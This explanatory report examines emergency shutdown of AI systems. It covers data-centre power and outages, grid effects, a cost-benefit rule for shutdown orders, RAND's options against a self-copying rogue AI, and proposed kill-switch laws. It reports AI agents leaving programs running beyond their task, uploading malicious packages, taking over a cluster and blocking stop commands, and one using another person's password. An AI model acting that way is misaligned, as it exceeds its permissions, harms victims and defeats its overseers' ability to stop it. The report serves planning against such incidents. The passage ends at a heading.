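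The security company Irregular found that Kimi K3 was more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that the gap with closed models may be shrinking on some long tasks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on one of Irregular's tests. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now succeeded too.

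The practical gap for an attacker may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the public versions of the closed models have safeguards that AISI and CAISI switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

Closed models have also improved since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, this network had no deliberately planted route. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, attackers could run a model this capable on their own hardware by about the middle of 2027. That date is a rough guide, because a single large advance in closed models may take more or less time to copy.

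### Other ways around the switch

An attacker could skip the wait by stealing a closed model's weights. The thief could then run the model without contacting the developer, who could not revoke access or monitor its use. The thief would still need enough specialised chips to run it. OpenAI has tightened access to its weights since the July incident.

An attacker who loses access to one hosted model can also switch to another company's. This may take little more than a different API address and key, though the new model may be weaker or refuse requests that the old one accepted. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale could help several companies respond to the same technique, but they would not learn from it whom the others had banned.

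The same model may also be available through several sellers. Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and these sellers did not all regain access at the same time in July. To withdraw a model quickly, the developer needs every seller to act. To ban one user, it may need help from the cloud company that holds the user's account. Open-weight models are even harder to withdraw, because any cloud company can host them without depending on the developer.

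A finished program, such as the ransomware ENCFORGE, can run without an AI model. OpenAI's agents left programs running on Hugging Face's servers, and one agent posted on the message board that another's programs were still sending back output every few minutes and blocking its work. Programs like these can keep running after the developer stops every agent, so the victim has to find and remove them.

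## What happens when a large data centre is shut down in an emergency?

Engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails, so cutting the power line is not enough to stop one quickly. An operator with time to close programs properly can save nearly all the data. A sudden stop may corrupt files and ruin some disks, and recovery can take hours even if the power was off for only 20 minutes.

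### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre at high voltage, which a substation lowers before the power enters the building. Inside, the power passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which stores enough energy to run the computers for a few minutes, and then to the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. If the grid fails, the UPS immediately supplies power while diesel generators start. The generators can then run the site for as long as they have fuel.

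The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the power grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the main types of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A central battery unit typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts, while a small unit inside a rack supplies 3 to 4 kilowatts. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, whose spin keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over.

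Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a data centre needs constant cooling. In a room with 1 MW of computers and 1,000 cubic metres of air, the air would warm by about 0.8°C a second if the cooling stopped and the air absorbed all the heat. In practice, the equipment and walls absorb much of it, but the servers could still overheat within minutes. Servers normally switch themselves off before the heat damages them, which can be as abrupt as a power cut. In an emergency, the operator should therefore shut down the computers before the cooling.

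### Why cutting the grid supply may not stop the machines

On 29 June 2012, a storm interrupted the grid supply to AWS data centres in Northern Virginia. All but one kept running without affecting customers, according to AWS (2012). In the remaining building, the generators started but did not supply a steady voltage, although they had passed a full test seven weeks earlier. After the grid failed for the second time that evening, the computers ran on the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) for seven minutes, then began to lose power. Staff got the generators working by hand, and the building ran on them for just over 30 hours until the grid supply returned.

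If an official ordered the electricity company to disconnect a data centre, its computers might therefore still be running the next day. To stop them, someone has to shut them down through software or cut the power between the UPS and the racks. Many data centres have an emergency power-off control that cuts this power.

Cutting the power this way is harder if the batteries are in the racks. A 100 MW site would need 20 to 50 central battery units, but at least 25,000 of the smaller units that go in racks. Staff couldn't switch off that many by hand in an emergency, so the site would need one control that reached all of them.

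Some sites may not depend on the grid. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) mentions a rush for gas-fired generation as data centres expand. If a data centre has its own gas plant, the operator also has to stop the plant or disconnect it from the computers.

### Orderly shutdowns and power cuts

In an orderly shutdown, the operator first stops accepting new work and moves what it can to other sites. Programs finish writing their data, and databases close their files. The operator then shuts down each server's operating system and turns off the racks, leaving the cooling on until the equipment is no longer hot.

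How long this takes depends mostly on how much unsaved data is in working memory. A server that had to save a terabyte at 2 gigabytes a second would need more than eight minutes, longer than the UPS lasted in Virginia. Most servers have far less to save, because much of the data in their memory is also on disk.

Some services also have a second copy running elsewhere that can take over automatically, which is called failover. In the 2012 outage, most AWS databases with a standby copy in another group of buildings switched to it almost instantly, but a software bug stopped a small number from doing so. If an operator shut down every site at once, there would be no running site left to take over the work.

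A sudden power cut skips all these steps. Well-designed databases allow for this by recording each change in a log before making it. When the power returns, the database uses the log to finish or undo any incomplete change. It can do this only if the log reached the disk and the disk still works.

### Interrupted writes and dead disks

In the 2012 outage, the affected AWS building lacked full power for 20 minutes, from 8:04 to 8:24 p.m. Pacific time. Most of its virtual machines did not come back until between 11:15 p.m. and shortly after midnight, partly because a bottleneck slowed the servers as they started. Storage took longer. If the power had failed while data was being written to a storage volume, AWS returned the volume with all reading and writing paused so that the customer could check it for errors. By 2:45 a.m., more than six hours after the power returned, customers had received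 90 percent of these volumes.

Disks can also fail permanently. In June 2016, bad weather reduced the grid voltage at an AWS site in Sydney without cutting it off completely. The circuit breakers were slow to disconnect the site, and the energy in its flywheels drained into the weakened grid. AWS restored power after 81 minutes, and more than 80 percent of the affected machines and storage volumes were working about 75 minutes later. Recovering nearly all the machines took until the next morning.

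AWS permanently lost less than 0.01 percent of the storage volumes in that part of the Sydney region. It kept two copies of each volume on different servers in the same availability zone, which is one or more data centres that share a location and are meant to fail independently of other zones. Because both copies are in the same zone, a power cut can hit them at the same time, just as NotPetya hit Maersk's domain controllers at the same time.

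The lost fraction was tiny, but a shutdown of many sites could still affect many volumes. At 0.01 percent, the operator couldn't recover 1,000 out of ten million volumes. The Sydney figure is an upper limit from one event, so it can't predict the loss elsewhere. Customers with a backup in another zone or region could still restore their data.

### Losing a training run and losing a database

A sudden stop usually does less damage to AI training than to a customer's database. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters and the other numbers needed to continue. After a power cut, training can resume from the last checkpoint.

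Suppose 100,000 chips are training a model and save a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A sudden stop destroys at most half an hour of work on each chip, or 50,000 chip-hours in total, and 25,000 on average. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the largest loss would be $150,000, or about 0.02 percent of the computing in a 90-day run.

The loss could be larger if the power fails while the system is saving a checkpoint, because the new checkpoint may be unusable. The developer would then lose just over 30 minutes of work if it had kept the previous checkpoint, but could lose the entire run if it was overwriting its only one.

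The bigger loss is the time the chips are idle. Keeping all 100,000 off for a day wastes 2.4 million chip-hours, 48 times the largest loss of work. But the developer can make up for this by training for longer.

A customer's database may hold records that exist nowhere else and can't be recomputed. Suppose an online shop takes 200 orders a minute and makes a backup every night. If a power cut interrupts a few writes, the shop may lose only the last moments of data. But if the power cut destroys the disks just before the next backup, the shop could lose a full day's orders, which is 288,000.

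Running a finished model for customers falls between these cases. A user can repeat an interrupted question, but an AI agent stopped while changing a customer's files may leave them half changed.

### Four large outages

Four recent outages give some idea of how long recovery takes after different kinds of failure, though none involved an order to stop an AI system.

| Outage | Cause | What stopped | Recovery time |
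|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Faulty maintenance command | Connections between its data centres, and its services | About 6 hours |
| South Korean government, September 2025 | Battery fire | 709 government systems | 21 days for half, 95 days for all |
| AWS in Northern Virginia, October 2025 | Software error | A major database service and the launch of new machines | About 15 hours |
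| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Iranian drone strikes | Two availability zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one site in Bahrain | Mostly offline after 6 months |

The recovery times in South Korea and the Gulf include repairs that an ordinary shutdown would not require, because fire and water had destroyed equipment there. At Facebook and in Northern Virginia, the buildings and their power supplies were intact.

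### The fire in South Korea and the strikes in the Gulf

On 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion backup (UPS) batteries at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, when they caught fire. The fire destroyed all 384 batteries and damaged 96 computer systems. Staff shut down the other 551 systems as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. The government later raised the total from 647 systems to 709. It restored the air conditioning before it began restarting the computers in stages.

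The fire did not directly damage most of the systems, but many still took weeks to return. Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* reports that 357 were running after three weeks. If the first count was right, at least 194 of the systems that staff had shut down as a precaution were still off. They may have depended on burned equipment or on other systems that were not yet working.

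The government finished the recovery on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The outage affected postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and cremation bookings. Officials whose email had stopped working used private messaging services.

Tom's Hardware reported that 95 of the 96 damaged systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, a file store for government officials, which held 858 terabytes. The fire destroyed about eight years of work and affected roughly 17 percent of central government officials.

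The backups saved the data but could not keep the services running, because a backup on tape or disk must be restored to working machines before it can be used. None of the 96 damaged systems had a disaster recovery system, meaning a second set of servers ready to take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Only 4.3 percent of the servers at Daejeon had one.

The damage in the Gulf was worse because the strikes hit several sites at once. Iranian drones directly struck two AWS data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, Fortune reported in March 2026. The strikes started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

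AWS runs three availability zones in the UAE, and the strikes badly impaired two. The third kept working, but some of its services had problems because they relied on the damaged zones, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Customers who had spread their systems across two zones could have lost both.

In September, more than six months later, AWS was still telling customers to move to other regions and had given no date for full restoration (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers' data in Bahrain and the UAE was permanently lost. The strikes, fires and water damage make it impossible to tell how much data, if any, the power cut itself destroyed.

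### When engineers lose their own tools

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began when an engineer ran a command to check the capacity of the network linking its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A tool that should have blocked it was faulty, according to BTW Media. The data centres then withdrew the routes to Facebook's domain name system (DNS) servers, which translate web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use.

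Facebook's engineers relied on repair tools that used the same network and DNS that had failed. A separate emergency connection also failed, according to Facebook's account, quoted in a message on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2021). The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down. Once inside, they found the routers hard to modify even by hand, Engadget reported.

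After fixing its network, Facebook feared that restoring all its services at once would overload electrical systems and crash the services again, because the power used by individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts (Facebook, 2021). It restored them gradually, drawing on drills in which it had simulated major failures.

Any emergency shutdown could lock operators out in the same way if the tools for restarting the site run inside it. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping separate login and control systems at another site and shutting down the local ones last.

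The AWS outage of October 2025 shows that a service can be hard to restart even when the machines that depend on it never lose power. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two copies of a program that updated DNS records. One copy was unusually slow and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use, without an address.

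Engineers restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but customers could not launch new virtual machines normally for more than 11 hours after that. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each one every few minutes. During the outage it couldn't, so it no longer treated the servers as available for new virtual machines. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. This took so long that the attempts timed out before they finished, and the system added the retries to its queue.

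AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted parts of the management system. A backlog of network settings then delayed the new machines. Automatic health checks also classified healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, so engineers temporarily switched off automatic failover.

Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout. But some customers could not log in to AWS's control website, and customers could not open a support request for nearly three hours. A company in that position might be unable to stop its own machines through the usual controls.

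ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) says the outage lasted over 15 hours. That fits Amazon's statement that all services were back to normal by 3:01 p.m. Pacific time on 20 October. AWS's detailed report adds that repairs to some data-analysis systems continued until 4:05 the next morning. Restarting a region after a complete shutdown would presumably be harder, because every server would have to boot up and reconnect.

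### How a sudden shutdown affects the power grid

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at each moment. If a large customer such as a data centre suddenly stops drawing power, the stations briefly produce too much. Their generators speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal level (60 hertz in North America), and the voltage rises too. Large changes in either can damage equipment or make more customers and power stations disconnect.

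On 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia that were using about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid within minutes. A part designed to protect a high-voltage line against lightning had failed. Safety equipment disconnected the line in a fraction of a second, as it should, but then automatically tried to reconnect it several times. This caused six drops in voltage in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

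Many data centres had controls that counted such drops. According to NERC, a typical setting was to switch to backup power after three drops in a minute and stay on it until a person switched back. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then disconnected from the grid. Data Center Dynamics reported that 60 data centres were involved. Much of the load did not return for hours.

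The grid coped with the sudden loss of demand. Its frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes, and operators switched off some equipment to lower the voltage. The data centres kept running on backup power, but the grid would have lost the same demand just as suddenly if they had shut down completely.

Another such loss occurred in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, puts it at about 1,500 MW. NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 MW and compared a loss of that size to a large nuclear power plant, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

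The largest event so far came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of demand left the grid. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of PJM and the local electricity company, Dominion. A cable had pulled loose from its fitting on a high-voltage line, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts properly and the fitting had overheated. The first data centres to switch to backup power had been using 2,970 MW. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect about a minute later.

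PJM's total load fell by almost 4 percent. The frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, and PJM took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limits. This time the data centres returned within 30 minutes. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but the second wave shows that one large disconnection can cause another.

### Larger sites and new rules

A single AI site could soon have as large an effect as all the data centres in those events. If a 1,000 MW AI data centre stopped at once, the grid would lose two thirds as much load as it did in the July 2024 event. In May 2026, authorities approved a campus in Utah that would need 9,000 MW, more than twice what the whole state typically uses, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. The planned complex in Abu Dhabi would need 5,000 MW. The developers of both sites may build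 less than planned or spread the construction over many years.

A government order to shut down every data centre in an area could also have a large effect on the grid. Data centres in Virginia's Loudoun County can together use about 4,250 MW, according to Dominion's figures. Shutting them all down at full load would remove slightly more than PJM lost in July 2026.

NERC issued its highest-level alert about data centres in May 2026, after finding that grid companies did not have adequate procedures for the risk. It had examined about 33,300 MW of operating data-centre load. For 77 percent of that load, the companies' computer models could not predict how the data centres would respond to a disturbance. Grid operators might therefore not know what else would disconnect if they had to shut down one large site.

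On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales between US states, ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by the end of the year. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that the order is also a step towards regulating data centres directly. The first standards will mainly cover how data centres connect to the grid and what information they must supply. Wharton expects the minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance to follow in 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

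Rules that keep data centres connected through brief faults would reduce accidental losses of load, but a deliberate shutdown needs a limit on how fast the load can fall. Cutting 3,000 MW evenly over half an hour would lower the load by 100 MW a minute. PJM dealt with a sudden loss of 3,800 MW in nine minutes, so it could probably manage this slower reduction, especially with advance notice. Half an hour would also give many operators time to save their data.

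Suddenly reconnecting a large data centre can also leave the grid short of power, so NERC advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect. A data centre may use extra power at first to cool its rooms and recharge its batteries. Large sites would therefore have to restart in stages, even if their users wanted everything back at once.

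## Would shutting down data centres stop the attack or add to the damage?

Shutting down a data centre can stop an attack that depends on the computers inside it, but does little against programs running elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that shutdown works when people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines they can reach and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Whether a data-destroying attack meets these conditions depends mostly on where the AI and the malware are running.

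### Four scenarios

The table leaves aside the disk failures and slow restarts that can follow any shutdown.

| Scenario | What a shutdown would stop | What would continue | Narrower measure that would do about as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's agents use a hosted model | New commands from the model, if every site that runs it closes | Programs the agents have already started on victims' machines | The AI company suspends the account, or the whole model if it can't find the account |
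| Agents run on machines rented from several cloud companies | Agents at the sites that close | Agents everywhere else, which may replace the lost ones | All the cloud companies suspend the attacker's accounts at about the same time |
| Malware is already running on victims' own computers | Almost nothing | Encryption, deletion and spread | Victims isolate their machines |
| A developer's agents malfunction inside one cluster | Every agent in the cluster | Anything the agents have left running on other systems | The developer stops the agents and cuts the cluster's outside connections |

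An AI company that hosts a model usually serves many customers from the same machines. Suspending the attacker's account would have the same effect on the attack as shutting down the data centres, without cutting off the other customers. Neither step would recall commands the AI agents have already sent. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for the financial industry, points out that tasks waiting in a queue may still run after the model has gone offline.

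Stopping agents also doesn't remove the files they have already published. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, researchers attributed to a swarm of OpenAI agents more than 2,000 malicious packages uploaded in May 2026 to RubyGems, a public registry of code. Even if the agents had been stopped, programmers could have gone on downloading the packages until the registry took them down.

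An attack run from rented machines is harder to stop. Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 agents, 250 with each of four cloud companies, and the government closes all of one company's data centres. If the attacker's software replaces the lost agents within 10 minutes and the attack lasts 10 hours, the shutdown removes about 0.4 percent of the agents' total working time. Suspending the attacker's accounts at one company would achieve just as little, but it would be much less disruptive, so all four companies could do it together and repeat it whenever the attacker opened new accounts.

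Someone has to find the agents before shutting down the data centres they run on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists locating a rogue AI's hardware among the abilities an emergency shutdown would need. If all the agents call the same hosted model, its developer can cut them off without knowing where they are, but this doesn't work if they run an open-weight model.

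Shutting down a data centre is least useful when malware is already running on office computers, and it can add to the damage. If the data centre that hosts a company's device-management service shuts down, infected laptops keep encrypting files, and the company may lose the console it needs to isolate them. Malware with a dead man's switch might also delete files when it loses its connection. If the infected machines are servers in the data centre, cutting the power stops the encryption, but the operator can usually pause or disconnect just those servers.

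A shutdown makes the most sense when the malfunction is in one developer's cluster, because a single owner knows where the agents are and few outsiders depend on the machines. Stopping the agents through software should be enough as long as the developer controls that software. If agents take over the cluster, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and block commands to stop, cutting power to the racks may be the only quick way to end the attack.

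Companies are trying to make narrower shutdowns faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company Salesforce that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's whole account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce claims the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An agent that has found someone else's password, as the one at PocketOS did, would be harder to stop this way.

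### Failover can keep the attack going

Shutting down one data centre may not stop an attacker's AI agents, because the failover that keeps a bank's website running after a fire can also keep the agents running. Commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes, so closing one centre may only slow the service down.

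How much a shutdown disrupts a service depends on the spare capacity at its remaining sites. Suppose a service runs at three sites, each using 60 percent of its capacity. If one closes, the other two can take over its work and run at 90 percent. If two close, the last site receives 180 percent of the work it can handle, so almost half the requests fail. Those failures affect legitimate customers as well as the attacker, and some of the attacker's requests still get through. After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026, an academic warned in Fortune that losing several sites in a zone could leave too little capacity to handle all the work.

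The strikes also show that local authorities can shut down a data centre completely. Fire departments cut both the grid supply and the generators at one site in the United Arab Emirates, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026). Amazon then advised customers to move their work to unaffected regions, as Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026) reported. An attacker renting machines there could also have moved to another region.

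An operator can prevent this by switching off failover for the dangerous service before closing the site. But the operator has to know which service that is, and if it knows, it can probably stop the service without closing any site.

### Hospitals, banks and the defenders themselves

A large data centre often serves customers who have nothing to do with the attack. The National (2026) reported that the damage in the Gulf impaired services that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on. A-Team Insight warns that trading, settlement and risk systems in financial markets may all depend on the same infrastructure, so a shutdown could interrupt payments and trades already under way.

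Hospitals could face the same problem. In October 2026, the UK government published a policy offering large AI data centres faster access to the grid if they meet certain tests. The security test includes providing secure computing for the NHS, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). If AI and hospital systems share buildings, an emergency shutdown could leave doctors without patient records. Hospitals would then probably have to cancel appointments, as they did during WannaCry.

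*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips away from other important computing for this reason. It also suggests unplugging particular chips or servers while the rest of the building keeps its power, and using cameras or inspectors to confirm that they are off. This would keep a hospital's database running if it were on separate machines, but it would not help a hospital whose software relies on the model.

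Security teams also rely on the cloud. Their activity logs, backups and email may all be hosted by the provider whose data centres would be shut down. Without the logs and backups, a company can't see which machines the intruder reached or start restoring its data. Many teams also use AI models to sort alarms, as Hugging Face did when it detected OpenAI's agents. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to know which defenders it would cut off and whether those defenders had another way to work.

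### An attacker or a false report could trigger the switch

A switch that can shut down many data centres is an attractive target. An attacker who can't break into a thousand companies might instead steal the credentials for the switch or persuade one official to use it.

It might not be difficult to persuade the government to shut down data centres during a confusing week like the one in November 2026, when some people blamed rogue AI agents for ordinary outages. A shutdown that week would have caused a disaster in response to an attack that wasn't happening.

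Building the switch into hardware would not remove this risk. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Withholding the authorisation would stop a rogue system on any of these chips it had rented or stolen. But an intruder who took over the system that issues authorisations could shut down everyone else's chips in the same way. The think tank says existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

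Foreign control is a related worry. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, argues that dependence on overseas providers already gives other countries an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. ITPro also cites a survey by the technology company Proton, in which 74 percent of respondents said they worried about losing access to services. Civo and Proton benefit from this concern because they sell alternatives to American cloud services. But Anthropic's withdrawal of two models after a US government order shows that the dependence is real.

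Several precautions make misuse of shutdown orders harder. An order can require approval from two officials, who use accounts and phones that don't depend on the networks under attack. It can cover only named sites and expire after a few hours unless someone renews it. The operator can call the official back to confirm the order before acting. Every check takes time, so the strictest ones make the most sense for the largest shutdowns.

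### A rule for deciding

Officials can compare the likely benefit of a shutdown with its cost. The rule is to shut down when

p × f × L > C

where p is the probability that the threat is real, L is the damage it would still cause if nobody stopped it, f is the share of that damage a shutdown would prevent, and C is the cost of the shutdown.

Suppose the shutdown costs $1 billion and the remaining damage would be $10 billion. If the agents run on several clouds and the fraction of damage the shutdown would prevent, f, is only 0.2, it would prevent $2 billion of damage in a real attack. The probability that the attack is real, p, must then exceed 0.5 for the shutdown to be worth its cost. If the agents are all in one cluster and f is 0.8, it would prevent $8 billion, and p only has to exceed 0.125. If f is below 0.1, the shutdown isn't worth its cost even when the attack is certain.

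Estimating p is difficult because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one occurs on 100 days out of 100,000, and a monitoring system raises an alarm on 90 percent of those days and 1 percent of ordinary days. It will produce 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so a single alarm means a real emergency only 8 percent of the time. That is too low for a shutdown in either example. If a second system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its mistakes are independent of the first system's, p rises to 89 percent. The mistakes might not be independent, though, because one faulty update could set off both systems.

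The absence of an alarm from a monitoring system is also weak evidence of safety. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, it missed the same 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

The rule also doesn't compare the shutdown with alternatives. Suppose that suspending accounts would prevent 70 percent of the damage for $50 million, while the $1 billion shutdown would prevent 80 percent. At p = 0.5, the shutdown passes the test with an expected net benefit of $3 billion, but suspending the accounts would yield $3.45 billion. The shutdown would be the better choice only if p were above 0.95, because it costs $950 million more and prevents at most another $1 billion in damage.

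Officials could also wait before deciding. Suppose p is 0.3, f is 0.8 and investigators could establish within an hour whether the attack is real. Shutting down immediately has an expected net benefit of $1.4 billion. If the attack moves slowly and L would still be $9 billion after an hour, waiting is worth more, about $1.9 billion, because officials would avoid a needless shutdown 70 percent of the time. If it moves fast and L would have fallen to $4 billion, waiting is worth only about $0.7 billion. When an attack could move fast, officials may therefore have to shut down while they still think the alarm is probably false.

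When L is very large, the rule can also justify a shutdown even if an attack is very unlikely. If someone claims that a threat could do $10 trillion of damage, and f is 0.8, the rule supports a $1 billion shutdown at any probability above one in 8,000. An attacker could exploit this by inventing a threat that officials feel is too terrible to ignore. Officials would need to ask for evidence of the scale of the damage as well as the existence of the attack.

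A dollar figure is a poor measure of some losses, such as a delayed operation or the destruction of a family's only photographs. The rule also adds everyone's losses together, so it would allow a shutdown that ruined a few small businesses to save a large company slightly more than they lost. Compensating those businesses could make that fairer, but someone would have to fund it.

### RAND's last resorts

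Governments might consider much more drastic measures if an AI system had copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. It deals only with a system that presents an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and the continuity of the US government. An ordinary wiper attack would not come close to justifying any of these measures.

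One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field about tenfold, and other building materials also provide some protection. Without trying it, nobody can know how much equipment would fail.

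The strongest part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a field above 75 percent of the peak over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulses would probably damage power grids needed for the response, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war. If the authorities know which data centres to target, Vermeer thinks cutting power to them would probably be better.

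Another option is to shut down the global internet so that the AI can't spread or coordinate its copies. The largest network operators could stop announcing routes, which would make most of the internet unreachable, as Facebook's data centres became when they withdrew their routes in 2021. Many of those operators are outside the United States, so the US government might have more control over DNS, the internet's address system. Nine of the 12 organisations that run DNS root servers are headquartered in the US. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead.

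Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine, and organise that work without the internet.

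The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while others would find and delete it. The programs sent to delete it could have whole data centres to run on, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But a program that people can reliably control might be too limited to defeat the rogue AI, and a less limited one might itself get out of control. Vermeer suggests giving the resource-consuming programs a kill switch if possible, but warns that the rogue AI could find and use it.

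Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, though they are still speculative. They also need the data centres and networks that a broad shutdown would close. Vermeer suggests using the programs before restricting the internet, and leaving the pulse until last. Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and that planning with other countries beforehand would allow faster and more limited responses.

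### The case for preparing a shutdown anyway

The strongest argument for preparation is that narrower measures can fail, and a government can't improvise a good shutdown in an hour, as the players in RAND's exercise recognised. A government that has mapped which racks run AI, which customers need moving and who can switch off failover could stop more of the attack with less disruption to other services. If this cut the cost of a shutdown from $1 billion to $200 million, the probability needed to justify it in the one-cluster example would fall from 12.5 to 2.5 percent.

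A shutdown can also be useful without destroying every copy of an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that containment means removing a system's ability to operate freely and spread, and that a contained system can survive until people deal with it. The most capable models need many specialised chips. If an attacker's agents lose a large site full of these chips, ordinary rented machines may not be an adequate replacement.

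The UK government has rejected proposals for an emergency switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports a spokesperson as saying that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good objection when the agents run abroad or can move there, but it is much weaker when they are in a British data centre and their owner has lost control of them. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar case for being able to intervene when attackers use data centres in the UK.

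Stopping OpenAI's agents on the first day would have cut short the attack on Hugging Face. But a shutdown power probably wouldn't have kept this year's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic from starting, because, as an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar, they came from poor configuration and monitoring.

Preparation is worth paying for only if its benefit exceeds the risk of misuse. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that only a shutdown could stop, with the same $10 billion at stake, f at 0.8 and a shutdown that costs $1 billion. The switch would save an average of $70 million a year. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year that an attacker or a false report triggers it, the average loss is $20 million, which leaves $50 million a year to pay for equipment, staff and drills. If the chance of a wrongful shutdown were 7 percent, the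 average loss would equal the average saving, leaving nothing to pay for the switch itself.

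## Who could order a shutdown, and what would the proposed laws require?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a law designed for shutting down an AI system in an emergency. When US officials wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, they used export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. Legislators in both countries have proposed emergency powers, and California officials have recommended such a power for their state. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model from the EU market, but the law it would use is better suited to problems that develop slowly than to fast ones.

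### The AI Kill Switch Act

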